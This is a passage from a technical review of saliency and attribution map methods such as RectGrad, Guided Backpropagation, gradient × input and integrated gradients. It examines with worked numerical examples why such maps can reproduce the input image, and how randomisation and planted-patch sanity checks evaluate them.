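|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5° | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.38 | +1 | 0.38 |
| 22.5° | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.92 | +1 | 0.92 |
| −22.5° | (0.92, −0.38) | 0.92 | −1 | −0.92 |
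| −67.5° | (0.38, −0.92) | 0.38 | −1 | −0.38 |

Each rule computes the map by multiplying the weight vector of each unit it lets through by the gradient arriving at that unit, then adding the results. The plain gradient uses all four active units. Guided Backpropagation drops the two with a negative gradient. RectGrad, with a threshold of 0.38, keeps only the unit at 22.5°.

The cosine similarity between a map and the image measures how closely they resemble each other, regardless of scale. It is 1 if the map is a scaled copy of the image and 0 if the two are at right angles.

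| Rule | Map, without multiplying by the input | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 2.61) | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1.31, 1.31) | 0.71 |
| RectGrad, top unit only | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.92 |

The plain gradient correctly describes how this network responds to small changes. Brightening the black pixel by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.026. Brightening the white pixel has no effect, because the units that raise the score and the units that lower it gain equally. The RectGrad map omits the multiplication, so it is also a No Bias RectGrad map, yet it gives the white pixel more than twice the score of the black one.

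The white pixel supplies the whole activation of the unit at 22.5°, which adds 0.92 to the class score, and this partly justifies RectGrad's result. But the pixel also supplies the activation of the unit at −22.5°, which subtracts 0.92, and RectGrad's rule discards this negative contribution.

Suppose a second class receives the opposite gradients, so its score falls whenever the first one rises. The plain gradient reverses to (0, −2.61). RectGrad switches to the unit at −22.5° and gives (0.92, −0.38), which still has a cosine of 0.71 with RectGrad's map for the first class.

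### Why random filters can redraw an image

Nie and colleagues proved a general result for Guided Backpropagation in a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. Every weight is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Let y be one patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects that filter's unit to the class score. Up to scale, Guided Backpropagation returns this average for the patch:

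(1/N) · Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · 1(wᵢ·y > 0) · wᵢ

With enough filters, the average approaches its expected value. Since vᵢ and wᵢ are independent, the expected value splits into two factors:

E[max(v, 0)] · E[1(w·y > 0) · w] = c/√(2π) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

The first factor is the average of the positive gradients and is the same for every class. The second contains the image. A random filter is equally likely to lean to either side of the patch, so the components perpendicular to the patch cancel. But only filters that point towards the patch are active, so the components along it add up to the patch divided by its length ‖y‖. Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

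For the plain gradient, the first factor is E[v], which is zero because positive and negative weights cancel. The image drops out of the average and leaves noise. Deconvolution ignores whether a unit was active, so the second factor becomes E[w], which is also zero, and the result in this network is again noise. Adding a max-pooling layer lets Deconvolution recover the image as well, because pooling usually selects active units.

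The proof treats all patches as vectors of equal length and ignores the image borders. If the lengths differed, Guided Backpropagation would amplify faint patches relative to strong ones, so the copy would keep the patterns but distort their contrast.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. According to Nie and colleagues, filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours need at most around a thousand to bring the error below 0.1. Their experiments suggest that fewer can be enough for a recognisable picture. With 256 random 7 by 7 pixel filters, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable tabby cat, while the plain gradient and Deconvolution produced noise. A network whose hidden units each took the entire image as input could not match a convolutional network with 64 filters, even with 70,000 units and a smaller image.

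### From random to trained networks

The theorem does not apply directly to a trained network, because its filters are learned. Nie and colleagues argue that Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image in such a network. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and fades from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches.

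They tested this on VGG-16 by loading trained weights only up to a chosen layer and leaving the rest random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more of the background disappeared. Once all the convolutional layers were loaded, the maps looked almost the same whether the final, fully connected layers were trained or random. So the maps depended on what the convolutional layers had learned, but hardly at all on the fully connected layers, which turn the detected patterns into a class.

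Their explanation for this is less secure than the theorem. They observed that two units in the first fully connected layer had weights with very similar distributions, and inferred that the modified gradients of any two units in that layer would be nearly the same. But two units can have the same set of weights in a different arrangement and respond to different things. Their comparison over 10,000 ImageNet images is better evidence. They computed maps for two random classes per image, and the distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, in both a trained and a random VGG-16.

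### Does the result extend to RectGrad?

Zheng and colleagues treat RectGrad by name. They define a filtering rule as ordinary backpropagation with some terms set to zero at each layer. The rule is a negative filtering rule if, whenever it removes something, the gradient it passes down has a larger dot product with the activations below than the unfiltered gradient would have:

⟨A, filtered gradient⟩ > ⟨A, unfiltered gradient⟩

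Here A is the list of activations in the layer below, and the angle brackets mean the dot product. In a network without constants, each side equals the sum of the importance scores of the units that pass their gradient. In the eight-unit example, the sum is 0 for the plain gradient, 1.31 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.92 for RectGrad, so both modified rules satisfy the condition.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a network with one hidden layer and no constants. The weights are random, independent and isotropic, which means that every direction is equally likely, and their mean is zero. If there are enough hidden units, any negative filtering rule gives

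R(x) ≈ x

after the map and the image have the same length. A Gaussian distribution is isotropic, so this covers the earlier theorem's case and others besides.

Zheng and colleagues state that RectGrad is always a negative filtering rule because it removes negative terms. This is true at a threshold of zero. At a higher threshold, RectGrad also removes positive terms and can fail to be a negative filtering rule. For example, if three units have importance scores of 3, 2 and 1, the unfiltered sum is 6, but keeping only the top unit reduces it to 3.

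A symmetry argument still gives the theorem's conclusion for RectGrad. In a random network with one hidden layer, whether a unit passes its gradient depends only on that gradient and on how strongly the unit's weights match the image, not on the direction of the weights' component perpendicular to the image. The perpendicular components therefore cancel on average, as they did for Guided Backpropagation. With a threshold of zero or more, every unit that passes its gradient adds a positive amount in the direction of the image, so RectGrad's average map is proportional to the image.

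Unlike in the eight-unit example, a stricter threshold can move the map further from the image, because using fewer units leaves more noise. For a patch of 27 numbers, with 256 random Gaussian filters and arriving gradients of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, Guided Backpropagation passes about 64 units, and the cosine between its map and the patch is roughly 0.78. RectGrad at q = 98 passes about five units, and the cosine is roughly 0.69. Those five filters individually match the patch better, but there are too few to average out their differences.

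Deeper networks need a further argument because the gradient reaching a hidden layer is no longer independent of the activations there. A second theorem in the same paper compares two gradients at a hidden layer, one proportional to its activations and one random. If the layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the proportional gradient produces a map at least as close to the input as the random one does. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the resemblance builds up from layer to layer. But the theorem compares only these two extremes, so it doesn't prove that a partial resemblance in one layer always increases the resemblance in the next.

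In a test on VGG16, the cosine similarity between the map and the image rose as RectGrad's rule replaced the chain rule in more layers, starting from the top. This happened with both random and trained weights, but the similarity was much higher with random ones. The trained weight vectors were further from orthogonal and varied more in length, which may partly explain the difference.

The same paper shows maps of a bird made without each method's final step, so its RectGrad maps, at q = 90, are effectively No Bias RectGrad maps. The map resembled the original photograph with random weights, but with trained weights the background leaves and branches faded and the edges of the bird remained. This is the most direct published evidence that the image still shows in the map after the multiplication is removed, although it is a visual comparison on one architecture.

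### A copy of the image, or the information the network uses?

Zheng and colleagues don't regard the resemblance as a fault in itself. They think these maps show the input information that the network uses, and that the mistake is to read them as importance scores. A feature that fades from the map has failed to activate units further up, so its fading reflects the network's behavior.

They support this reading with a CIFAR-10 experiment in which they fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a ResNet18 classifier as if they were images and measured how much its output changed. The classifier's original prediction was more likely to be correct when the output stayed similar, so the maps carried information that mattered to the network. The experiment did not include RectGrad.

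Not all the information that gets through a network affects its decision. Kim and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network let background features through about as readily as object features, although blanking out the background had less effect on its decision. A map of everything that activates units would include that background. It would also show a clear picture for a random network, which has learned nothing to base a decision on.

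### The reply from RectGrad's designers

When Kim and colleagues published RectGrad, they gave two reasons why the 2018 theorem should not apply. RectGrad's threshold depends on the product of activation and gradient, which does not have a Gaussian distribution, and the threshold varies from layer to layer.

The first reason would also exempt Guided Backpropagation, which the theorem covers. Kim and colleagues proved that Guided Backpropagation uses the same product with a threshold of zero. The theorem's proof assumes that the weights are Gaussian, but not that the products are. The second reason is stronger in a deep network, where no theorem establishes what RectGrad's changing thresholds do. But a network with one hidden layer has only one threshold, and the symmetry argument applies to any threshold that isn't negative.

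They also offered experimental evidence, using a test from Nie and colleagues. The test uses an adversarial example, an image changed slightly to make the classifier fail. The fast gradient sign method creates one by shifting every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. A map that explains the decision should change with the predicted class, whereas a map that copies the image should stay almost the same because the image barely changes.

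In the original test, VGG-16 classified the altered photograph of a panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution maps hardly changed. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with Inception V4 and a shift of 0.01 per pixel value. They reported that RectGrad's maps changed a lot and judged that only those maps matched the predicted classes.

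In other examples, neither RectGrad's maps nor the other methods' maps changed much, so the researchers concluded that RectGrad was at least as sensitive to the class as its competitors. They suggested that these images might have been close to the boundary between two classes, where the attack could change the prediction without changing the hidden units much. This is plausible, but they did not check it.

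A large change in the map also doesn't rule out image recovery. At q = 98, a small disturbance can alter which 2% of units exceed the threshold, so the map may show a different fragment of the same photograph. In the eight-unit example, reversing the gradients changes RectGrad's map from (0.92, 0.38) to (0.92, −0.38), but both have a cosine of 0.92 with the image. The adversarial test can detect a method whose map never changes, but it can't distinguish a faithful explanation from a shifting selection of image parts.

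In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of activations in a layer of a trained VGG16 or the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two starting points gave clearly different maps from the lower layers, but the difference disappeared in the upper layers, for both RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation. If this holds more generally, choosing important units near the class score may have little influence on the final map, because the backward pass through the lower layers largely determines it.

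### Maps for different classes

Sixt and colleagues tested RectGrad, at q = 98, and other methods that modify backpropagation on 200 images. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They concluded that the maps from RectGrad and every other such method they tried, except DeepLIFT, do not depend on the weights of the later layers.

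In one test, the researchers used structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, to compare an image's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The methods they classed as failing scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The same two groups appeared when they replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer.

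Another test measured where the information about the class disappears. Sixt and colleagues replaced the gradient at an upper layer with two different lists of random numbers and passed each down through the network. If the lower layers preserve the difference, the results should still point in different directions. Instead, they converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for all but two of the modified rules. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and basic LRP, the latter of which is equivalent to gradient × input in these networks.

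These figures describe groups of methods, not RectGrad alone. SSIM may also overstate the similarity of RectGrad's maps, since two mostly blank maps agree over most of their area. The cosine test is less prone to this problem. It also measures similarity in the hidden layers, before any multiplication by the input, so its result should also apply to No Bias RectGrad.

A more serious doubt is whether Sixt and colleagues tested RectGrad itself. They describe it as setting the lowest q per cent of the gradient to zero, whereas the original rule ranks units by activation times gradient. If their program followed this description literally, they tested a closely related rule instead.

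### A theorem that does not cover RectGrad

Sixt and colleagues also proved a theorem that readers could easily take as the explanation for RectGrad's failure. The theorem covers rules that multiply the scores at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, such as the z⁺-rule, a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. Under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting list of scores into a multiple of the same list.

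A small matrix shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer turns the scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Starting from (1, 0), three layers give (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). Starting from (0, 1), they give (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). The starting vectors are at right angles, but after three layers the cosine of the angle between the results is 0.997. As this would suggest, the z⁺-rule on VGG-16 produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

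RectGrad multiplies by the network's ordinary weights, many of which are negative, so this theorem doesn't apply. Its backward pass is also nonlinear, because the threshold blocks units based on the gradient that reaches them. Sixt and colleagues describe the failure of RectGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution as different, and refer to the image-recovery analysis for an explanation. They measured convergence for these methods experimentally, without a rank-1 proof.

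Zheng and colleagues showed that the effect on the modified methods' maps depends on how the network's upper layers are changed. When they set most of the weights in VGG16's upper layers to zero instead of replacing them with random numbers, the maps lost much of their content. Random weights leave enough varied units for the image to re-form, but the few weights left after zeroing may not.

### Dark regions under the threshold

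Brocki and Chung's correction leaves the backward rule unchanged, so No Bias RectGrad should still recover the image to whatever extent that rule does. This is an inference, since they did not test their corrected maps for image recovery. The symmetry argument supports it for random weights, and the bird maps support it for VGG16. It remains unknown how much of a corrected map at q = 98 comes from image recovery in a trained network.

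The threshold may also hide dark regions by itself. Suppose a second part of the image has the values (0.1, 0), the same pattern as before at a tenth of the brightness, and feeds eight units with the same weights and arriving gradients. The same units are active, so the plain gradient is again (0, 2.61), and Guided Backpropagation also gives the same result as before. But the activations are a tenth as large, so the highest importance scores are 0.09 and 0.04, compared with 0.92 and 0.38 in the bright part.

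Since RectGrad ranks all the units of a layer together, the top two units both come from the bright part. If it keeps only those, the dark part gets a score of zero, even though nothing is multiplied by the input. If pixel values were centred on mid-grey, the weakest patches in this network would be flat grey ones.

This example has no constants, which can change the outcome in a real network. A unit with negative weights and a positive constant is most active when its patch is dark, and a network that relies on black objects may well learn such units. Brocki and Chung found nonzero scores inside their black box, which suggests that some of their network's units stayed active there. If a network has few such units, dark regions could fade from the corrected map too, even without multiplication by the input.

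## Do the maps change when the model is randomised?

An attribution map should depend on what the model has learned. One way to check this is to destroy that learning and recompute the map for the same image. If the new map resembles the old one, much of what it shows must come from somewhere else, such as the image. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea in 2018. Both help in studying the final multiplication, because randomising a network changes its gradients but not the image that multiplies them.

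### Random weights and random labels

The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. The cascading form starts at the output layer and works down until the whole network is random, producing a new map at each stage. Another form randomises a single layer and leaves the rest trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3 in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

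For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. Large networks can memorise shuffled labels, and these reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways: the rank correlation of the scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity (SSIM), and a comparison of edge directions in each part of the map. To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. All four measures averaged close to zero, so a value clearly above zero means a real resemblance.

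The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed with random weights, at any stage of the cascade. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight in an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same. RectGrad behaved like Guided Backpropagation when Sixt and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020.

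### The bird that stays visible

The gradient × input and integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, still showed a recognisable outline of the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM and the edge measure. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

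The label test gave a similar result. In maps from a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, many attributions had changed sign but the digit was still clear. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

To find out where the resemblance came from, Adebayo and colleagues ran a test without a network. For each ImageNet image x, they drew two random vectors, u and v, and compared the products x · u and x · v. Neither product contains information about a model, so anything the two share must come from the image. The image dominated both products, even when u and v differed drastically. They concluded that methods that approximate gradient × input could mostly return the input whenever the gradient looks like noise.

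The four-pixel image from earlier shows how this can happen:

| Pixel | Value x | u | x · u | v | x · v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Dark grey | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.22 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Near-white | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The rank correlation between the two products is 1 if we ignore their signs, because both then rank the pixels from darkest to brightest, and −0.4 if we keep them. The −0.4 means little with only four pixels, but over many pixels the signed correlation averages zero, because two random signs are as likely to differ as to agree.

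### Signs, black pixels and the display

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that the high correlations came from the way Adebayo and colleagues had processed the scores. The analysis of MNIST had ignored the signs of the scores and included the black background, which makes up nearly 80% of a typical image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every background pixel a score of exactly zero for any network.

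These shared zeros are enough to produce an almost perfect correlation. Suppose a fraction k of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then

ρ = 3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern in a simulation, where the correlation passed 0.8 with half the pixels at zero. They then compared trained and randomised networks on 50 MNIST images, using only non-black pixels. The correlation of the absolute values dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised and levelled off at around 0.4, about what they measured for the image multiplied by noise.

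They called the higher correlation an artefact of the baseline. This criticism of the measure is right, because two unrelated networks would also have scored close to 1. But the artefact also confirms the input bias, since the image and the baseline fixed the scores of four pixels in five regardless of the network.

Sundararajan and Taly also objected to how the maps were displayed. When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The scores from a random network also nearly cancel, as completeness requires when the class score falls towards the baseline's, but the usual display hides this by stretching each map to the full range of brightness.

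A viewer who sees the signs and totals can therefore tell the maps apart more easily, but the outline of the 8 is still visible because the background remains at zero. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that researchers need to study further how people interpret these pictures, and they did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients can be trusted.

### Edges in a plain gradient

An outline in a randomised map doesn't always come from the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results. Each pixel away from the border falls in nine overlapping patches, and each patch feeds one ReLU unit. The plain gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active units among those nine.

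Inside a uniform area, all nine units receive the same input, so they are all active or all inactive, and the gradient is the same everywhere. Near an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. The map therefore traces the image's edges even if the filter is random. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes a similar effect in the Inception v3 maps from SmoothGrad, which doesn't multiply by the input. As the weights became random, the maps came to look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

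To isolate the effect of the multiplication, one has to compare the same method with and without it.

### Integrated gradients with and without the multiplication

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of integrated gradients. The "global" version keeps the final multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline, and the "local" version omits it.

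On an Inception image classifier, the global map still showed the image's structure as more layers were randomised, while the local map looked random from the third stage. The SSIM between the original and randomised maps was about half as high for the local version. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the global map kept the shape of the digit, while the local map again looked random. These results are the most direct evidence that multiplying by the input makes the image's structure appear in the map, which Brocki and Chung had suggested a year earlier but not tested.

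The evidence comes from very few images. The main graphs show one example with ten random draws of the weights at each stage, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues checked the pattern on ten images. The large gap between the two versions is still informative because they differ only in the factor.

A low SSIM is less informative by itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that noise does very well on this measure. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

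(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore do very well on the test. The local map's lower SSIM shows that it contains less of the image, but not that it explains the network better.

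Removing the multiplication doesn't help every method. Guided Backpropagation, which never multiplies by the input, still failed when Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested it.

### Why text gave a different result

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model that they had trained further to label sentences from the SST2 dataset as positive or negative. Here the maps changed both with and without the multiplication, and the typical cosine similarity between the original and randomised maps was close to zero in both cases.

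They explain this by how a language model represents its input. Each token, a word or part of a word, becomes a long list of numbers called an embedding. Nobody can interpret these numbers individually, so researchers add up their attributions to get one score per token. After randomisation, the products in this sum are a patternless mix of positive and negative values that largely cancel. Embeddings also lack the visible structure of an image, such as outlines and dark backgrounds, so multiplying by the input carries less structure into the attributions.

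Part of the contrast probably comes from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Cosine similarity takes sign into account, so two maps made by multiplying the same image by unrelated random gradients would also score about zero. When they used signed rank correlation for both images and text, the correlation dropped to around zero for images too, whether or not they multiplied by the input. These results don't show that multiplying by the input is harmless in language models.

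The paper also reports infidelity scores that seem to favour the local version strongly, but the two versions were tested on different input changes. Infidelity is the squared error when a map is used to predict how the output changes with the input, so lower is better. For the trained Inception network, the average was 0.0001 for the local version, which omits the multiplication, and 2.84 for the global version, which includes it. The local version was tested on small random disturbances, and the global version on the entire difference between the image and the baseline.

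A larger change allows a larger error, and squaring widens the gap. Completeness also guarantees that exact integrated gradients predict the change from the baseline perfectly. The 2.84 therefore mostly comes from approximating the integral with a sum, and it doesn't show that the multiplied map is thousands of times less faithful.

Comparing infidelity scores between networks is also risky, because they depend on the scale of the output. If all of a network's class scores double, the infidelity quadruples. Randomising only the final layer of Inception lowered the global version's score from 2.84 to 0.06, perhaps because the random layer produced smaller outputs.

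### Making the classes compete

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove the traces of the image from gradient × input maps while still multiplying the gradient by the input. In their maps for a handwritten 3, the digit was clearly visible for every class they displayed, including "5" and "7", so much of what the maps shared could not explain why the network chose "3".

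Gupta and Arora's method, Competitive Gradient ⊙ Input (CGI), computes a map for every class and compares the maps at each pixel. It keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class scores higher there, and a negative score only if no other class scores lower. It sets all other scores to zero. Gupta and Arora justify the comparison by completeness, which makes each pixel's score like a vote for a class. A pixel with a higher score for another class is therefore weak evidence for the chosen one.

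Suppose the four-pixel model has two more classes, B and C, with gradients of (3, 1, 4, −2) and (1, −1, 2, −1):

| Pixel | Chosen class | Class B | Class C | CGI | Competition without the multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Dark grey (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-white (0.9) | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

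The mid-grey pixel contributes more to the chosen class than any other pixel does, but it contributes even more to class B, so CGI removes it. The resulting map shows which pixels favour the chosen class over all the others, rather than how much each pixel added to the class score.

On VGG-19, a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes, the CGI map of a bird became almost blank as soon as any layer was randomised, while the gradient × input map still showed the bird. Competition also removed the digit from the maps of a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels. When Gupta and Arora added competition to LRP on VGG-16, it greatly reduced the bird's outline but did not eliminate it. All of these results are pictures, without similarity scores.

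The map goes blank because Gupta and Arora's rule removes most of the chosen class's scores. In a random network with n classes, each class is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel, so they estimate that the rule removes the chosen class's score with probability 1 − 1/n. The rule also keeps a negative score if it is the lowest of any class, so if the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the share kept is closer to 2/n. That is 0.2% of the scores with 1,000 classes and 20% with ten.

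Whether CGI passes the randomisation test depends partly on how many classes the network has. With two classes, CGI keeps three-quarters of the chosen class's scores. It always keeps the chosen class's score when the two classes' scores have opposite signs, and keeps it half the time when they have the same sign. The map from a random two-class network would therefore still show most of the picture. Many two-class networks also have a single output, so there is no second score to compare.

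In a trained network, the competition is less destructive. Gupta and Arora found that the predicted class often has a score two to four times as high as the others, which helps it have the highest score at a given pixel. The scores also tend to be concentrated. If most of each class's score falls on 20% of the pixels, chosen independently for each class, two classes compete for only about 4% of all pixels.

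A method can pass the test and still have input bias. CGI still gives the black pixel a score of zero, because the product of its gradient and input is zero for every class. The last column of the table shows the same rule applied to the gradients alone, where the black pixel keeps its score of −4.

The competition doesn't need the multiplication by the input. At a given pixel, every class's gradient is multiplied by the same value. A negative value reverses the order of the classes and a positive one preserves it, but the rule accepts either the highest or the lowest score, so the same pixels survive. The multiplication only rescales the surviving scores and removes pixels with a value of zero. Gupta and Arora tested competition with gradient × input and LRP, but not with the plain gradient, where their justification from completeness would no longer apply.

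### Does the choice of task matter?

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because the correct attribution is the same for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this objection using MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the image. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network relies on the digit to classify it. If both maps show the digit, that is little evidence for or against the attribution method. They suspected that ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, since most of its photographs show a single centred object.

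They designed tasks in which trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by whichever picture came from a particular group of five classes. A ResNet18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

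In their examples, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object when the network was trained and produced different-looking maps when it was random. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now passed.

This shows that a Guided Backpropagation map can depend on training, but it does not overturn the earlier finding. Nie and colleagues had found that these maps depend mainly on the convolutional layers. A network that learns to ignore baboons can suppress them in those layers, which will change the map even if the map is insensitive to the final layers. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye.

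They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Gradient × input would probably pass their tasks as well, because an irrelevant object with a gradient near zero stays faint after multiplication. The method would still miss the relevant object if that object were black.

### What a random network still has in common with the trained one

Binder and colleagues raised a different objection to the cascading test, which randomises layers from the output down and so leaves the lower layers trained until late in the process. If those lower layers don't respond to part of the image, such as a smooth lake, that part can't affect the output, whatever the random weights above them. A faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised, so the two maps should look partly alike.

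Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random, although the network uses them differently. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. Binder and colleagues proved a result implying that, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

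Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have overstated the damage to the network.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all. They advise against using it to rank the methods that pass, because a method may rank higher just because its maps are noisier. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules did worse than gradient × input on the randomisation test, but better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the prediction.

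The argument about strong activations also partly justifies multiplying by the input. A bright pixel contributes more to a weighted sum than a dark one with the same weight, even if the weight is random. If a map is supposed to show contributions, bright pixels should remain prominent in a random network, so the bird's persistence doesn't prove that gradient × input miscalculates them. But a viewer can't take the visible outline as evidence of what the network has learned, because the same outline appears when the network has learned nothing.

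### Revised tests and recent results

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revisions of the parameter randomisation test. Smooth MPRT averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. Efficient MPRT replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison of two maps with a measure of whether the map becomes more complex when the model is randomised, on the assumption that a random model should produce a more disordered explanation. CGI would probably do badly on this version, because its maps become nearly blank and so presumably simpler.

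The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the test result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the attribution maps of an image transformer on medical images. After full randomisation, the model's built-in map appears to clearly fail by cosine similarity, at 0.963 with the original, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Maps with no negative scores easily reach a high cosine. For example, two unrelated maps whose scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.96. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine, at 0.628.

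*Playing the network backward* (2026) examined both the maps and individual paths from the output back towards the input. The paths changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, but some of the maps kept their structure. On a fully randomised VGG-16, ε-LRP, which is closely related to gradient × input, retained an absolute rank correlation of 0.341. Images with similar maps did not necessarily have similar paths, so a map that survives randomisation may not show that the computation has changed.

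Researchers still run the test despite these objections, often for a more modest purpose. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, cites Binder and colleagues' criticism and uses randomisation only as a complementary diagnostic. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

The results for images may not carry over to other kinds of data. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied integrated gradients and gradient × input to a weather model similar to GraphCast, which represents the atmosphere as a graph. It randomised all the weights at once, in five ways, and found that both methods did fairly well, contrary to the earlier reports. The study also compared the trained and randomised models' maps with the input itself. This comparison is useful because a correlation between a random model's map and its input is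 a direct sign of input bias.

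## What do planted answers and pixel removal show?

The randomisation tests check whether an attribution map depends on what the model has learned, but a map that does can still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers commonly check the pixels in two ways. They plant something in the images so that they know in advance which pixels matter, or they remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops.

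### A patch that doesn't matter

Kim and colleagues returned to the CIFAR-10 network they had trained with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels in every image. They argued that a reasonable method should give the patch almost no attribution, because it was irrelevant to the class. For each test image, they summed the absolute scores inside the patch. RectGrad with proportional redistribution gave the patch the least attribution, followed closely by ordinary RectGrad and DeepLIFT. The other methods, including the plain gradient and gradient × input, all gave it non-trivial amounts.

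A completely blank map would get a perfect result on this test, and RectGrad's maps are mostly blank at a high threshold. To compensate, Kim and colleagues deleted the low scores from the competing maps until they were about as sparse. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still can't show whether the scores outside the patch are right. RectGrad also did best on two other measurements, but a blank map would get a perfect result on those too. One was the amount of attribution on the background of 100 images, and the other was total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores.

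RectGrad does well on Kim and colleagues' irrelevant patch of random colours but fails on Brocki and Chung's black box, a relevant planted patch that it scored at zero. If Kim and colleagues had planted a patch whose pixels were all stored as zero, every method that multiplies by the input would have scored it at zero and passed perfectly, even on an untrained network. A planted test therefore needs both relevant and irrelevant patches, each in the colour stored as zero and in other colours.

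### Circles, squares and zero

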